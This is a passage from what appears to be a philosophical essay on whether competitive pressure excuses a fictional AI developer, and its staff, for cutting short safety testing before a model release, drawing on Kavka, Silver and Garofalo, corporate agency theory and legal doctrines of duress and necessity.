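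One of Kavka's cases is close to Pelham's. Company X wants to advertise a dangerous product deceptively because an unscrupulous competitor, Y, threatens it. X's owners and staff could probably survive its failure, and the courts might give it some help. The advertisements would hurt consumers and an honest competitor, Z. Kavka finds that none of his restrictions clearly settles the matter alone, but together they make the advertising wrong. Pelham's decision looks worse than X's, because people in hospital cannot protect themselves by being sceptical of an advertisement.

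Kavka argues that two apparent wrongs can make a right, so his restrictions are conditions on a justification. He discusses excuses only in his notes. In one of them he suggests that if a violator has a great deal at stake, and the harm to others only barely outweighs it, the act is wrong but it may be appropriate to excuse it or punish it less. That could help a developer that came close to being justified, but Pelham did not come close.

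Hughes, in *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, is less permissive than Kavka about one class of rules. He argues that a business must obey tax law, property law and other laws that settle who may use which resources, even if law-breaking rivals then put it out of business. Every business relies on other people to respect its property, including people who think they have been treated unfairly. If it evades tax because its competitors do, it cannot consistently complain when an annoyed member of the public shoplifts from it to make up for some unfairness. Hughes makes an exception for people who would otherwise lose their only livelihood and die as a result, such as domestic workers whose untaxed wages barely feed them.

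A law on safety testing would be a borderline case for Hughes. His argument covers laws against air pollution, because they give the public a right to clean air, but not laws against possessing dangerous objects. He thinks competitive pressure probably does justify breaking some of the laws his argument doesn't cover.

### Heath's objection

The philosopher Joseph Heath objected in 2018 that defence and offence differ only in what the violator is thinking. In the passage that Silver and Garofalo quote, he says that in a collective action problem "everyone regards the actions of everyone else as 'offensive' and their own as 'defensive.'" The distinction then makes matters worse, because everyone feels entitled to break the rule.

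Kuch's *The market, competition, and structural exploitation* describes how this can happen to a fairly decent company. A meat supplier notices that a competitor's prices are remarkably low. The competitor may have found a cheaper way to produce meat, or it may be mixing in rotten meat. The supplier cannot find out which, assumes the worst, and starts mixing in rotten meat itself. AI developers often know as little about one another. A rival that releases a model after three weeks may have skipped most of its tests, or it may have automated them. If Pelham heard about the "much lighter testing" from a recruiter, it was defending itself against a rumoured threat.

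Heath overstates the difficulty a little. An outsider can check whether the rival had broken the rule and what evidence the company had at the time, even without knowing what the manager was thinking. But the company usually makes this judgment itself, in a hurry, and with money depending on the answer. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes holds that "no man is a fit arbitrator in his own cause" and that people in a dispute should submit to a third party's judgment. Frontier developers could likewise let an outside body decide whether a rival's conduct warrants a response.

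### Net competitive disadvantage

Silver and Garofalo accept much of Heath's criticism and rebuild the excuse. On their account, an agent has it if two conditions hold:

- (a) it has no assurance that others will act in accordance with the norms that protect it from invasion;
- (b) it has to violate some norm to avoid a setback that would make it unlikely to secure its vital interests.

Silver and Garofalo argue that many companies meet condition (a) even where the state works well. Governments stop companies from blowing up one another's factories but let them take one another's customers until some go bankrupt, and many regulations exist to make competition fiercer. They compare this to a government that forces people to fight to the death for the public's amusement. Such a government may set rules for the fight without making the fighters safe.

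Condition (a), though, is about whether others will keep to certain norms, and ordinary competition breaks none of them. *Competition Wrongs*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes the usual view that a competitor with a better product "is not answerable to those who fall by the wayside". Silver and Garofalo can reply that what matters is security in general, whoever is in the right. But then nearly every company in a competitive market meets condition (a), and only condition (b) can limit the excuse.

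To apply (b), they borrow a concept from business strategy. A company has the excuse only if keeping the rule would have left it at a net competitive disadvantage, after counting the advantages it has elsewhere. This is partly a reply to Heath. How threatened the managers felt is beside the point, because what counts is the disadvantage that reasonable managers would have recognised. (The excuse also requires that a company's interests matter morally in their own right, which most philosophers who hold companies responsible do not accept.)

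The breach must also be necessary. The company has no excuse if reasonable managers could have seen a less unethical way to avoid the disadvantage, or if it could absorb the loss and still be ahead overall. The company must prove that the market is structured so that only bad conduct would have protected it. Even if it proves this, it may face prosecution and have to compensate its victims.

The necessity requirement improves on Kavka's distinction, but "disadvantage" is too weak a word for what (b) describes. Silver and Garofalo assume that survival is among a company's vital interests and say that a competitive disadvantage threatens those interests. Sometimes it does, as when Hughes imagines makers of identical widgets with tiny profit margins, one of whom breaks a costly law and cuts its price. The others cannot lawfully match that price without losing money on every sale. But plenty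 of companies survive for decades with higher costs or fewer customers than the market leader. A developer in third place is always at a disadvantage, and it would be strange if that gave it a permanent excuse.

### The first company to break the rule

Silver and Garofalo go further and say that a first mover may also be excused. If the first company to act in an industry has a demonstrated advantage, a company that holds back will fall behind. They therefore find it intuitively appropriate to excuse a company for being the first to adopt an unethical strategy, if this was necessary. Kavka would call this an offensive violation, since nobody else has yet broken the rule.

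Suppose Pelham and one rival compete for 100 customers. Both have planned eight weeks of testing, and whoever releases first will take customers from the other. The table lists Pelham's customers first, then the rival's.

| | Rival finishes its test | Rival cuts its test |
|---|---|---|
| Pelham finishes its test | 50 and 50 | 30 and 70 |
| Pelham cuts its test | 70 and 30 | 50 and 50 |

Neither Pelham nor its rival has cut its test yet, but neither can be sure the other won't. Pelham can argue that it needs to cut its test because it might otherwise drop from 50 customers to 30, and the rival can argue the same. If that loss is large enough and neither company can avoid it another way, whichever cuts first has an excuse, and the other then has an even better one. Each company ends up with the 50 customers it started with, the public gets two undertested models, and we may not blame anyone.

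The example also brings back the problem of temptation. Pelham's fear of dropping to 30 and its hope of rising to 70 are both reasons to do the same thing, but only the fear could help to excuse it. When two companies divide a fixed number of customers, one company's gain is the other's loss, so Pelham can always describe its hope as a fear. Silver and Garofalo wanted a test that did not depend on the company's state of mind, but here we cannot tell self-protection from greed without considering it.

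They would probably answer that a cut based on a guess about the rival is rarely necessary, which is right and rules out many cases. Pelham could have proposed that both companies finish their tests and let an outsider check. Claassen and Gerbrandy (2018) describe a legal problem with such agreements in *Doing Good Together*. On a purely economic view of competition law, agreements between firms are suspect because they may raise prices for consumers. A private call to the rival would therefore be risky, but asking the competition authority for advice or making the offer in public would be much less so. A company that tried neither can hardly show that it had no alternative.

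Necessity, though, concerns only what the company needed to do to protect itself, and Silver and Garofalo's conditions do not weigh the breach's effects on other people. A company could satisfy them while putting thousands of strangers in danger to save itself from a moderate loss. Kavka's fourth restriction fills this gap if we loosen it to suit an excuse, so that the company's loss need not outweigh the harm to outsiders but the harm must not be far greater than the loss. The excuse becomes plausible if we add this restriction and also require a threat to the company's survival, rather than a mere disadvantage. A first mover could then qualify only in unusual cases, for instance if it had solid evidence that a rival was about to break the rule, could not have survived the consequences, and put outsiders at little risk.

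### Coercion without a coercer

Other writers have described market pressure as a kind of coercion that nobody carries out. In the preface to the first edition of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx wrote that he dealt with capitalists and landlords only as personifications of economic categories. He added that his standpoint, less than any other, could make the individual responsible for relations "whose creature he socially remains". He later mentions 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, that petitioned for legislation in 1863. They said competition prevented them from limiting children's working hours voluntarily.

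According to Kuch, this pressure builds up because each company tries to improve its position, partly from fear of the others, and each improvement forces the others to do a little more. No one intends the cumulative effect, which Max Weber called "masterless slavery". Kuch contrasts it with bribery among doctors. A doctor who takes bribes does not pressure other doctors to take them, but a supplier that saves money by exploiting people makes it more expensive for its competitors not to exploit people. Those competitors cannot easily leave the market either, because their investments, incomes and social standing depend on it.

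Bioethicists have debated a similar idea in medical research. The Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics, says coercion occurs when one person intentionally presents an overt threat of harm to another to obtain compliance. Jill Fisher, who studies clinical trials, argued in 2013 that researchers should also consider "structural coercion". A person without steady work may volunteer to test a new drug because she has no other acceptable way to pay her rent, even though nobody has threatened her and the consent form is in order.

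Structural coercion in this sense is a reason to doubt that the volunteer's consent was fully free, and to think that sponsors and governments owe her more protection. It is not primarily a defence of things she does to others. But suppose she hides that she took a different experimental drug last week, because she would lose the fee if she admitted it. Her results are misleading, and doctors later give patients the wrong dose. We would blame her less because she was about to lose her home. We would not have the same sympathy for a well-paid researcher who falsified results for a bonus, although he too works in a system that pressures everyone to produce results. The volunteer's excuse is that she had so few acceptable options, and the system is relevant only because it explains why.

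The same goes for companies. Marx denies that individuals are responsible for economic *relations*, and the pottery owners had not created the market for cheap crockery, but they did set the hours in their own factories. Kuch says he does not want to absolve exploiters. He allows that it may be just and reasonable to expect suppliers to lose income and status, and even to live on social security, rather than exploit anyone. He aims to explain why so many people fail to meet that expectation and what institutions could do about it.

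An explanation of this kind can still reduce blame if it shows that somebody else shares the fault. *Of Crimes, Excuses, and Extenuations* gives the example of duelling. The law of Hobbes's time punished duelling with death, but a man who refused a duel was held in contempt, and sometimes the sovereign himself thought him unfit for military command. Hobbes concluded that the sovereign should not punish a man rigorously for accepting a duel, because the sovereign was partly at fault. A government that demanded thorough safety tests and then gave its contracts to whichever developer released first would be in the same position. It would have good reason to be lenient with a developer that cut back its testing to win a contract, but patients harmed as a result would not.

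### Two years' cash or five weeks'

Suppose Pelham is a frontier developer with enough cash for two years. Its employees could find other jobs within a month, and its investors hold shares in many companies. Its market is insecure, but this does not threaten anyone's vital interests, so Pelham fails Kavka's second and third restrictions as well as the fourth. On Silver and Garofalo's account, it could probably have absorbed the cost of a five-week delay, and it had other ways to keep its customers. Structural coercion is also a weak excuse, since Pelham had acceptable options and the money to take them.

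Pelham might object that losses at the frontier compound, because having fewer customers leaves less money for computing, which makes the next model weaker and drives away more customers. This could happen, and the company's case would be stronger if a long delay would start such a decline. But Pelham would have to show that five weeks was enough. A company that could not survive a five-week delay could not survive a failed training run or a data centre fire either, and its managers should have dealt with that weakness long before the test began.

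Tarn is a fictional start-up with twelve employees and enough cash for five weeks. It has adapted an openly available model for office work. Its competitors have already stopped testing whether such products help attackers break into hospital networks, and no law requires them to test. Tarn's only large customer will leave unless Tarn releases its product this month. If Tarn skipped the tests too, its breach would be defensive under any definition, and its survival is at stake.

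The theories differ on whether that is enough. Kavka presumes that in most cases a company's destruction would seriously damage the life prospects of some of its owners or employees. Silver and Garofalo think it usually would not in a country with a decent welfare state, and Hughes's exception for people who might starve clearly does not cover software engineers. Silver and Garofalo's account also has an odd result here. They hold that very small firms are not moral agents distinct from their members, so Tarn itself cannot have the excuse, and its founder cannot claim it for herself because the state secures her vital interests. Yet a large company could still try to claim the excuse, even if it is in no danger of closing.

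It seems better to look at what Tarn could still do. It could ask its customer for a bridging payment, look for a buyer, or release the product without the features useful to an attacker. If it tried all of these and failed, its plea is much better than Pelham's, but with hospital networks at risk, the most it can expect is mitigation. Going out of business is a normal risk of starting one. Silver and Garofalo cite an American government figure that half of new businesses do not survive their first five years. Tarn's founder knew roughly what the odds were when she started, but the patients never agreed to share that risk.

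## Whether a company can be excused

Tarn's founder may well be frightened of losing her business. It is less clear that Tarn can be frightened, or that Pelham can, since a company has no nerves of its own. This matters because many excuses seem to exist for the sake of people who get frightened. A sceptic about corporate excuses might argue:

1. Excuses such as duress are concessions to human fear and frailty.
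2. Companies feel no fear and have no such frailty.
3. So companies cannot have these excuses.

If the sceptic is right, some of Pelham's managers may have an excuse for giving in to competitive pressure, but Pelham itself has to justify the shortened test or take full blame for it.

The claim about frailty fits some excuses better than others. Rich (2018), in *Can Corporations Experience Duress?*, thinks duress depends on a fear strong enough to override someone's usual moral reasoning. We would not excuse a man who helped mass murderers after calmly working out that his child's life was worth more than thousands of others. But the fair-opportunity theory of duress does not require panic. *The Power of Excuses* lists poverty, a looming work deadline and ignorance among the excuses people give, and ignorance is not a feeling. So the sceptic's argument rules out some excuses at most.

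The claim that companies feel nothing is more plausible, but it may rule out blame as well. According to an article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, telling right from wrong requires emotion, because you have to imagine how an act would feel to the person it affects, and companies have no emotions. If so, Pelham has no excuse only because it can't be blamed in the first place. A critic who wants to blame Pelham and also deny it every excuse has to explain why a company can be guilty but can never be excused.

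### What a company is

Some scholars consider a company a legal fiction or a web of contracts, which makes "Pelham did wrong" literally false. Others take the sentence as shorthand for a claim about certain people, such as the employees or shareholders. Hasnas (2019) calls corporate responsibility "metaphorical", because the public ascribes to the company what its employees did. He thinks lawsuits, regulators' penalties and lost reputation are enough to deal with corporate harm, and that criminal punishment of a company is unjust because it punishes people collectively. On these views Pelham can have no excuse of its own. Each manager may have one, but there is no company to judge in addition to the managers.

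Philosophers who believe companies are agents in their own right think something can be left over. Peter French argued in 1979 that a company's chain of command and decision-making rules turn what individuals do into acts of the company. In a passage that Silver and Garofalo quote, he says companies have an interest in reaching their goals "regardless of the transient self-interest of directors, managers, etc." Kendy Hess argues that a company acts from a standpoint of its own. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), base their argument partly on votes that produce a result no voter believes.

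Suppose a company will release a model only if it is secure, hard to misuse and reliable, and its three directors vote on each point separately.

| | Secure? | Hard to misuse? | Reliable? | Fit for release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The board, by majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company concludes that the model is fit for release, although every director thinks it isn't. All three voted honestly under a sensible procedure, so if the model does harm, it is tempting to say that the company made a mistake that none of them made. (The example is less clean than it looks, because any of them could have noticed the result and objected.)

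In *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, Piovarchy (2023) summarises List and Pettit's conditions for holding such a group responsible. The group must face a choice that matters morally, have the understanding and evidence to judge its options, and have the control to choose between them. Pelham meets all three. A company that meets these conditions can presumably also be excused if it could not have known something or had no real choice. But in *Corporate Criminal Liability in the Twenty-First Century*, Gómez-Jara Díez (2011) argues that only companies with enough internal complexity are capable of guilt, which would probably exclude Tarn, with its twelve employees.

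Cohen (2024) takes a position in between, holding that companies act only through their members but that some statements about corporate rights are true because they describe "large and complex sets of individual rights". Wringe (2024) replies that anyone who accepts such statements should also accept that companies exist. If we treat excuses as Cohen treats rights, it can be true that Pelham has an excuse, but only because of what we could fairly expect from its members.

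### Fear on the board

Rich accepts that companies are agents and asks why we readily attribute to them a desire for profit but not fear, when both are mental states. On her account, a company's members feel the fear, and it becomes the company's fear if it explains what the company does. If a board spends its whole marketing budget on an advertisement ridiculing a competitor that embarrassed it, we cannot fully explain the decision without mentioning anger, even if nobody voted to be angry.

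In a paper that Rich cites, the philosopher Stephanie Collins denied that organisations feel emotions but accepted that they can have states that serve the same function. Collins's later book *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023) treats members as material parts of an organisation, so a member's awareness of having done wrong in the organisation's name can be the organisation's own. Collins uses this idea to show that organisations can deserve blame. It also weakens the sceptic's argument, because if a member can be aware of guilt on a company's behalf, it is hard to see why they could not also be afraid on its behalf.

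Rich tests her view on two imaginary arms dealers, each with a board of five that votes on whether to sell weapons to a gang. At Guns Ltd., two directors want the sale for the money and three oppose it. The gang kidnaps the child of one opponent, who changes his vote, and the sale goes through. At The Right Guns, only one director wants the sale, so the gang kidnaps relatives of two others to get a majority. Neither company would have sold the weapons without the kidnappings. At The Right Guns, two of the three directors who voted for the sale did so out of fear. At Guns Ltd., only one did, and the other two voted out of greed, so Rich denies that the company acted out of fear.

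Even so, she would not excuse The Right Guns. Nobody had threatened the two directors who voted against the sale, and they should have done more to stop it, by going outside the board's procedures if necessary. She thinks the law should be stricter with companies than with individuals because people choose to create them and the state grants them privileges such as limited liability. She would excuse a company only if almost everyone in charge of the decision was afraid. Her example is a factory whose entire night shift is threatened into handing over explosives to someone who plans to blow up an empty building.

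Rich gives a good reply to the claim that companies cannot be afraid, but it does little to excuse Pelham because all her cases involve threats of violence. A board might really have acted from fear of a bad quarter, but we would still expect directors to resist that kind of fear. Pelham also had a safety team. If its members were calm and wanted to finish the test, they were in much the same position as the two directors who voted no, and their presence makes the company harder to excuse.

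### Whether a company's survival matters

A company might use the Hobbesian excuse, which doesn't require fear, that it had to break a rule to survive. Silver and Garofalo argue that the need to survive can excuse a company only if the company itself matters morally. A chess program has, in a loose sense, an interest in keeping its queen, but nobody has to consider that interest when deciding how to treat people.

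Like most defenders of corporate agency, List, Pettit and Hess deny that companies matter morally for their own sake, on the grounds that companies cannot suffer. Silver and Garofalo conclude that blaming a company is not unfair to it, since it has no claim to fairness. They also conclude that if a company harms people to save itself, we can still infer that it cared too little about them, because its survival was not worth protecting at their expense.

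Companies could have duties without having any claims, because being able to act on moral reasons is different from having welfare that counts. A newborn baby's welfare, for example, counts even though the baby has no duties.

Some philosophers think that companies have claims of their own. In 1982, Thomas Donaldson attributed minimal rights to them, including the rights to exist and to hire employees. Silver argued in 2019 that they meet the criteria of several theories of moral status. For example, if a thing's life goes well when it gets what it wants, and companies want things, then a company's life can go well or badly.

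Even on this view, survival isn't automatically a vital interest. If Pelham exists to make money for its shareholders, an orderly bankruptcy may at some point be the best way to do that. Morrison and Mota, whom Silver and Garofalo also discuss, think that a company's purpose is to sustain a "corporate mind", which would make survival vital. If a developer was founded to make AI safer, its stated purpose gives it a reason to survive only while it does that. And even if a company has some moral status, its survival could count for far less than a patient's.

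Another approach is to excuse the company by appealing to its members' interests. Kavka thought a company could defend itself on behalf of its members, though not for its own sake. Silver and Garofalo answer that a welfare state usually protects the members' vital interests, so the company usually can't appeal to those. Defenders of corporate agency also can't easily say that a company shares its members' interests, since they argue for corporate agency by pointing out how often a company's interests diverge from its members'.

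This reply is convincing for Pelham, whose staff could find other jobs within a month. It would be weaker for the only employer in a town without unemployment pay. There the workers could lose what they need to live on, and that loss would count even if the company's did not. But the excuse would then depend on the workers' situation, so the company could no longer use it once the workers had found other jobs.

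### Ignorance

In *Group excuse from blameless ignorance*, Brown assumes that groups are morally responsible and develops an account of when ignorance excuses them. For example, a government might say that it responded badly to the coronavirus because it did not know how infectious a new variant was. This can be a good excuse even if nobody in the government was afraid.

It can be hard to decide who in a company has to be ignorant for the company to be excused. Suppose an engineer at Pelham found a flaw in the second week of testing and reported it, but nobody read her report until after the release. The managers did not know about the flaw. But if nobody read the report because Pelham had never given anyone the job, the company is at fault for their ignorance and can't use it as an excuse.

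The problem is different for flaws that Pelham would have found in the missing five weeks, because Pelham caused its own ignorance of them. Goodrich argues that someone who unwittingly does wrong because of an earlier culpable act is also culpable to some degree for the later wrong, though not necessarily as much as if they had known. On this view, Pelham may be less to blame than a company that knew about such a flaw and released the model anyway, but it cannot escape blame by pleading ignorance.

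### Incapacity and corporate insanity

Incapacity is a more troubling excuse, because a company's founders can build it in. Piovarchy imagines a company, ACME Co., whose rules prevent it from ever putting the environment before profit. It destroys part of the Amazon rainforest and pollutes the groundwater. Under List and Pettit's conditions, ACME seems to have an excuse, since it could not have decided otherwise. Piovarchy finds this hard to believe, because a villager who learned how ACME makes decisions would have no less reason to blame it. He concludes that an agent deserves blame for the judgments its conduct expresses, and ACME's conduct expresses the judgment that poisoning someone's water is no reason to stop.

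An AI developer could get into the same position by signing an investment agreement that forbade it to delay a launch for safety reasons. If it later said it had been unable to wait, it would be describing a fault of its own. By contrast, when a company cannot help because the law forbids it or because it has run out of money, its failure doesn't show that it thinks the victims unimportant.

Diamantis (2021), in *The Corporate Insanity Defense*, goes furthest in giving companies an excuse based on incapacity. In moral terms insanity is an exemption, but American criminal lawyers usually call it an excuse. Statutes that allow the insanity defence make it available to any "defendant" or "person", terms that legally include companies. Diamantis found no company that had tried it.

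Diamantis thinks a company could qualify in two ways, depending on the state's test for insanity. One is that it lacks substantial capacity to control its conduct. He argues that if an employee gets around an excellent compliance programme, the company was in no position to control that employee. The engineering company Siemens pleaded guilty in an enormous bribery case in 2008 and then built a compliance department of 600 people, but by 2013 it was still reporting corruption investigations connected with its business in at least a dozen countries.

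The other way is for the company to lack the capacity to see that its conduct is criminal. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo were under pressure to open eight accounts for every customer, and they opened many without the customers' permission. Diamantis describes a sales culture so bad that many employees stopped noticing they were doing wrong.

Diamantis would deny the defence to companies whose managers deliberately created the bad culture, and to companies that knowingly put profit before people's lives. The Peanut Corporation of America, for example, detected salmonella at least twelve times in the months before an outbreak that killed nine people, and kept assuring customers that its products were safe. Diamantis thinks this kind of callousness is too common in business to count as the disease or defect that the law requires.

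A company that won could still have to compensate its victims, and experts would take charge of reforming it. Corporate Crime Reporter quotes Diamantis as saying that the company would operate under restrictions until the experts certified, and a court agreed, that it was no longer dangerous.

Diamantis argues that courts cannot dismiss the defence on the ground that companies are not moral agents, because that would undermine their power to convict companies of anything. But where a company's culture is the problem, he bases the defence on the interests of victims rather than on fairness to the company. Victims may gain more from a reformed company than from a fine that innocent shareholders pay. So someone could accept his proposal and still believe that companies have no moral claim to be excused.

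Pelham could not claim an excuse under either test. Its managers cut the safety test at a meeting, so no rogue employee had escaped their control, and they knew what they were cutting. A developer whose staff had raced for so long that a three-week safety test seemed normal would be closer to Wells Fargo. But if competition affects most developers this way, the condition is not abnormal, and Diamantis's own limit would probably exclude it.

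### Unfair demands and the excuses of states

States, like companies, have no feelings, but international law still lets them plead necessity, and a court does not have to ask whether the state was afraid. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The breach must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community. A state that contributed to the emergency cannot plead necessity.

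Argentina pleaded necessity after its economy collapsed in 2001. It had promised foreign investors in its gas industry to calculate their tariffs in dollars, and it cancelled the promise in the crisis. In *CMS v Argentina* (2005), an arbitration tribunal rejected the plea, partly because Argentina's own policies had contributed to the collapse. In *LG&E v Argentina* (2006), another tribunal accepted it for about seventeen months of the crisis.

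Lawyers disagree about whether necessity justifies a state's breach or excuses it. The Commission listed it among the "circumstances precluding wrongfulness", which sounds like a justification, but left open whether the state must pay for the damage. Vaughan Lowe, in *Precluding Wrongfulness or Responsibility: A Plea for Excuses* (1999), preferred to say that the state has broken the law but is not responsible for the breach, because calling the breach lawful would imply that the state did not have to keep its word. Federica Paddeu's *Justification and Excuse in International Law* (2018) argues that the distinction belongs in international law and makes a practical difference.

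Tanguay-Renaud (2011), in *Puzzling About State Excuses as an Instance of Group Excuses*, considers several objections to excusing states at all: they have no emotions, it is unclear how much their interests are worth, and we expect them to be far more impartial and level-headed than a frightened person. He concludes that states may still have some excuses, though not exactly the ones individuals have.

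A company's case is weaker than a state's, mainly because other companies can replace it. People may lose their courts, police and clean water when a state collapses, while a collapsed developer's customers switch to another product. Pelham would also fail the Commission's test, because it had other ways to limit its losses and because it put patients in serious danger.

The law of necessity, however, gives a model for an excuse that depends on how much we can reasonably demand. If companies do not matter in themselves, a demand on Pelham can be unfair only to the people who would be harmed if Pelham met it. That harm can be serious, for example if hundreds of employees would lose their pensions. So a company can have this kind of mitigation even if it has no feelings. But it has to show who would have suffered and how badly, which it cannot do with a forecast of lost revenue.

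### Standing to blame

Even if Pelham has no excuse, some critics may lack the standing to blame it, because they would be hypocritical to do so or were complicit in the wrong. Silver and Garofalo suggest that society may lack standing for both reasons. We are hypocritical to condemn a company if we would probably have done the same in its place. We also helped to bring the wrong about, because we designed markets to be fiercely competitive, could foresee that some companies would behave badly to survive in them, and have enjoyed the benefits.

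Predicting that a critic would have done the same thing isn't enough to show that she is a hypocrite. If it were, fewer of us could complain about a wrong the more tempting it was, because more of us would probably commit it, even though temptation doesn't excuse a wrong. Someone who suspects that she too would have cut the test can still say sincerely that cutting it was wrong, and that she would deserve blame if she did it.

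The charge of complicity is stronger, but it doesn't apply equally to everyone. An investor who pressed Pelham to grow faster is badly placed to condemn the shortened test, and so is a government that gave its contracts to whichever developer released first. Someone who pays for a chatbot and has never thought about how its makers test it is much less complicit, and a patient whose hospital was attacked may not be complicit at all.

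Silver and Garofalo go too far when they say that our lacking standing is equivalent to the company's being excused. An excuse gives everyone a reason to blame Pelham less because it concerns the wrongdoer, whereas a lack of standing concerns the critic. If a man who regularly drives drunk condemns another drunk driver, he is a hypocrite, but the other driver is no less guilty, and the cyclist whom that driver hit may still blame him fully. Likewise, the investor's complicity does not weaken the complaint of the patient, or of a rival developer that lost customers by finishing its own tests.

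Critics can also regain standing, for instance by admitting their part in the wrong and changing what they do. If the government stopped rewarding early releases and began to require full tests, it would have more standing to criticise Pelham, although Pelham's conduct would not have changed. Even before then, the government could order Pelham to compensate the people it harmed, because a regulator does not have to be blameless to do so.

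## Executives, engineers and founders under pressure

A patient who is entitled to blame Pelham fully may also want to know which people there to blame. Suppose Pelham's rules require both the engineer who runs the tests and the senior researcher in charge of them to certify that testing is complete before a release. On the Friday of the third week, the chief executive persuades the other managers to release the model and tells both employees to sign, which they do. The founder, who controls most of the votes, hears that afternoon that the test has stopped early and lets the release go ahead. All four could say afterwards that competition left them no choice.

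### Working in a company and acting for it

The rival's launch threatened Pelham's sales, not anyone's ability to pay rent. Silver and Garofalo draw a related distinction between acting in a firm and acting for it. The engineer acts in Pelham, but when the chief executive decides to release a model, he acts for Pelham and his decision is the firm's. They think earlier writers blurred this distinction. Kavka and Green gave examples of individuals with a market excuse, but those individuals are managers deciding what their firms will do, so the danger is mostly to the firm.

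Silver and Garofalo argue that most employees can't use market pressure as an excuse, because a welfare state usually secures their vital interests. Even someone who has put all her money into a company need not be ruined if it fails. But they allow that "Do X or else you're fired" may be a form of duress. If employers dominate their workers as often as some scholars believe, many employees may have the excuse of duress.

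Competitive pressure usually reaches an employee through her boss. Pelham's rival demanded nothing of the company, but Pelham's chief executive did make a demand of the engineer. If he also threatened to dismiss her, her case is closer to ordinary duress than the company's. An English criminal court would still refuse her the defence, because she was not threatened with violence, although the German court that acquitted the coachman took the loss of a job seriously. Her excuse would not cover the chief executive, who would have to answer for both the threat and the release.

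### Four people and one release

| | What refusing might cost | Savings and other work | Power over the release | Knowledge of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Her job and her visa | Two months' savings, and sixty days to find a new sponsor | Can refuse to sign, but a colleague could sign instead | Knows which tests have not run |
| Senior researcher | His post and some shares that are not yet his | Enough to retire on, and rivals would hire him | Can refuse, and Pelham would struggle to replace his signature | Knows what the missing tests were meant to find |
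| Chief executive | His post, if the board turned against him | Enough to retire on | Can delay the release | Has read the safety team's summary |
| Founder | Part of the value of his shares | A fortune, even after a bad year | Can overrule the chief executive | Knows only that the test was short |

The engineer is the hardest case for Silver and Garofalo because their argument relies on what governments do for citizens, and she is not a citizen. Unemployment benefit is little use to someone who has to leave the country within sixty days. They would probably say that she still lacks the market excuse, because the state keeps people secure in general, but that she may have the excuse of duress. The strength of that excuse depends on what she would go back to. Returning to a war would threaten her vital interests by anyone's standard, while returning to a city full of software jobs would be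 a setback.

She also had options short of losing her job. She could have asked for the instruction in writing, or signed with a note that five weeks of tests had not been run. The note would have made her certificate honest and left her with much less to excuse. If her boss refused any note and she then signed, she deserves far less blame than he does, but probably still some, because she knew the missing tests concerned attacks on hospitals.

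The senior researcher knew more and had less to lose. The shares he hoped to receive are closer to a temptation than a threat. He might say that he can do his research only at Pelham. Kavka has a similar example, in which the head of a firm will lose his life's work unless the firm does wrong. Silver and Garofalo answer that counting this as a vital interest stretches the idea too far. They seem right, though losing one's life's work is a real loss and might lead us to judge a small wrong less harshly.

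Pelham's researcher could also say that he had convinced himself the remaining tests would find nothing. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep-learning methods behind today's AI, admits to something similar in an open letter to researchers, *Bengio* (2026). For years he played down colleagues' warnings, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. This is understandable, but it is a poor excuse for Pelham's researcher, because he was best able to check his belief and had an obvious motive not to.

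The chief executive might lose his post by delaying, but he is rich, and resisting pressure from investors is part of his job. Bengio grants that the heads of AI companies face real constraints from shareholders, the profit motive and the race they believe they are in, but he rejects the conclusion that they must therefore press on. He also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling the UN Security Council, "We have a choice in front of us." An executive who says that cannot also claim to have no choice, though he can still argue that the choice is hard.

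Nobody can fire the founder, so he cannot claim that anyone threatened his job. His investors could refuse him more money, but that would be a threat to the company, and his choice of those investors is a matter of prior fault. His best plea is ignorance, since nobody told him what the missing weeks were for. But he could have found out with one phone call, and someone who can overrule the chief executive ought to make it.

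At Pelham, the engineer knew which safety tests had not been run but had no authority to hold back the model. The founder had that authority but did not ask about the tests. Many companies divide knowledge and authority in this way. If we excused her because she lacked power and him because he lacked information, a company could protect its whole staff from blame by keeping bad news from its leaders. The founder's ignorance should count in his favour only if he had made a serious effort to hear such news.

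### A manager's duty to the company

The chief executive may have another defence, that he owed it to Pelham to protect its sales. Silver and Garofalo consider a company that has a market excuse for some wrong and would benefit from committing it. Its managers cannot use that excuse for themselves, but they may think they have a duty to the company to commit the wrong on its behalf. Silver and Garofalo say this conflict might justify the managers, or might leave them neither justified nor excused. They leave the question open because it depends on where the duty to the company comes from and how strong it is.

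If managers' duty comes from the owners who appoint them to look after their interests, it cannot justify much. Owners can give managers only the permissions they have themselves. Pelham's shareholders would have no right to endanger hospital patients to protect their investment, so they cannot give the chief executive that right by hiring him. Similarly, a babysitter who has promised to have the children home by six may not drive through red lights to keep her promise. Even if the company had an excuse, the chief executive would still not have permission to endanger patients.

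A duty to the company can still decide a close case, such as the one where the missing weeks of testing covered only jokes in poor taste. The law also gives the chief executive more freedom than this defence suggests. American courts generally do not second-guess directors who make an informed decision in good faith, and waiting five weeks to find out whether a product is dangerous is easy to defend as good for the company.

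Loyalty works better as mitigation. We would think less badly of a chief executive who cut the test to save his colleagues' jobs than of one who did it for a bonus. But the pay of Pelham's chief executive probably rises and falls with the company's sales, which would have given him a selfish reason to cut the test too. Pelham's minutes mention customers but not staff. He would be easier to believe if he had offered to give up his bonus before he proposed cutting the test.

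### The resignations and dismissals of autumn 2026

Several people left frontier developers in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he also said researchers at both companies could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

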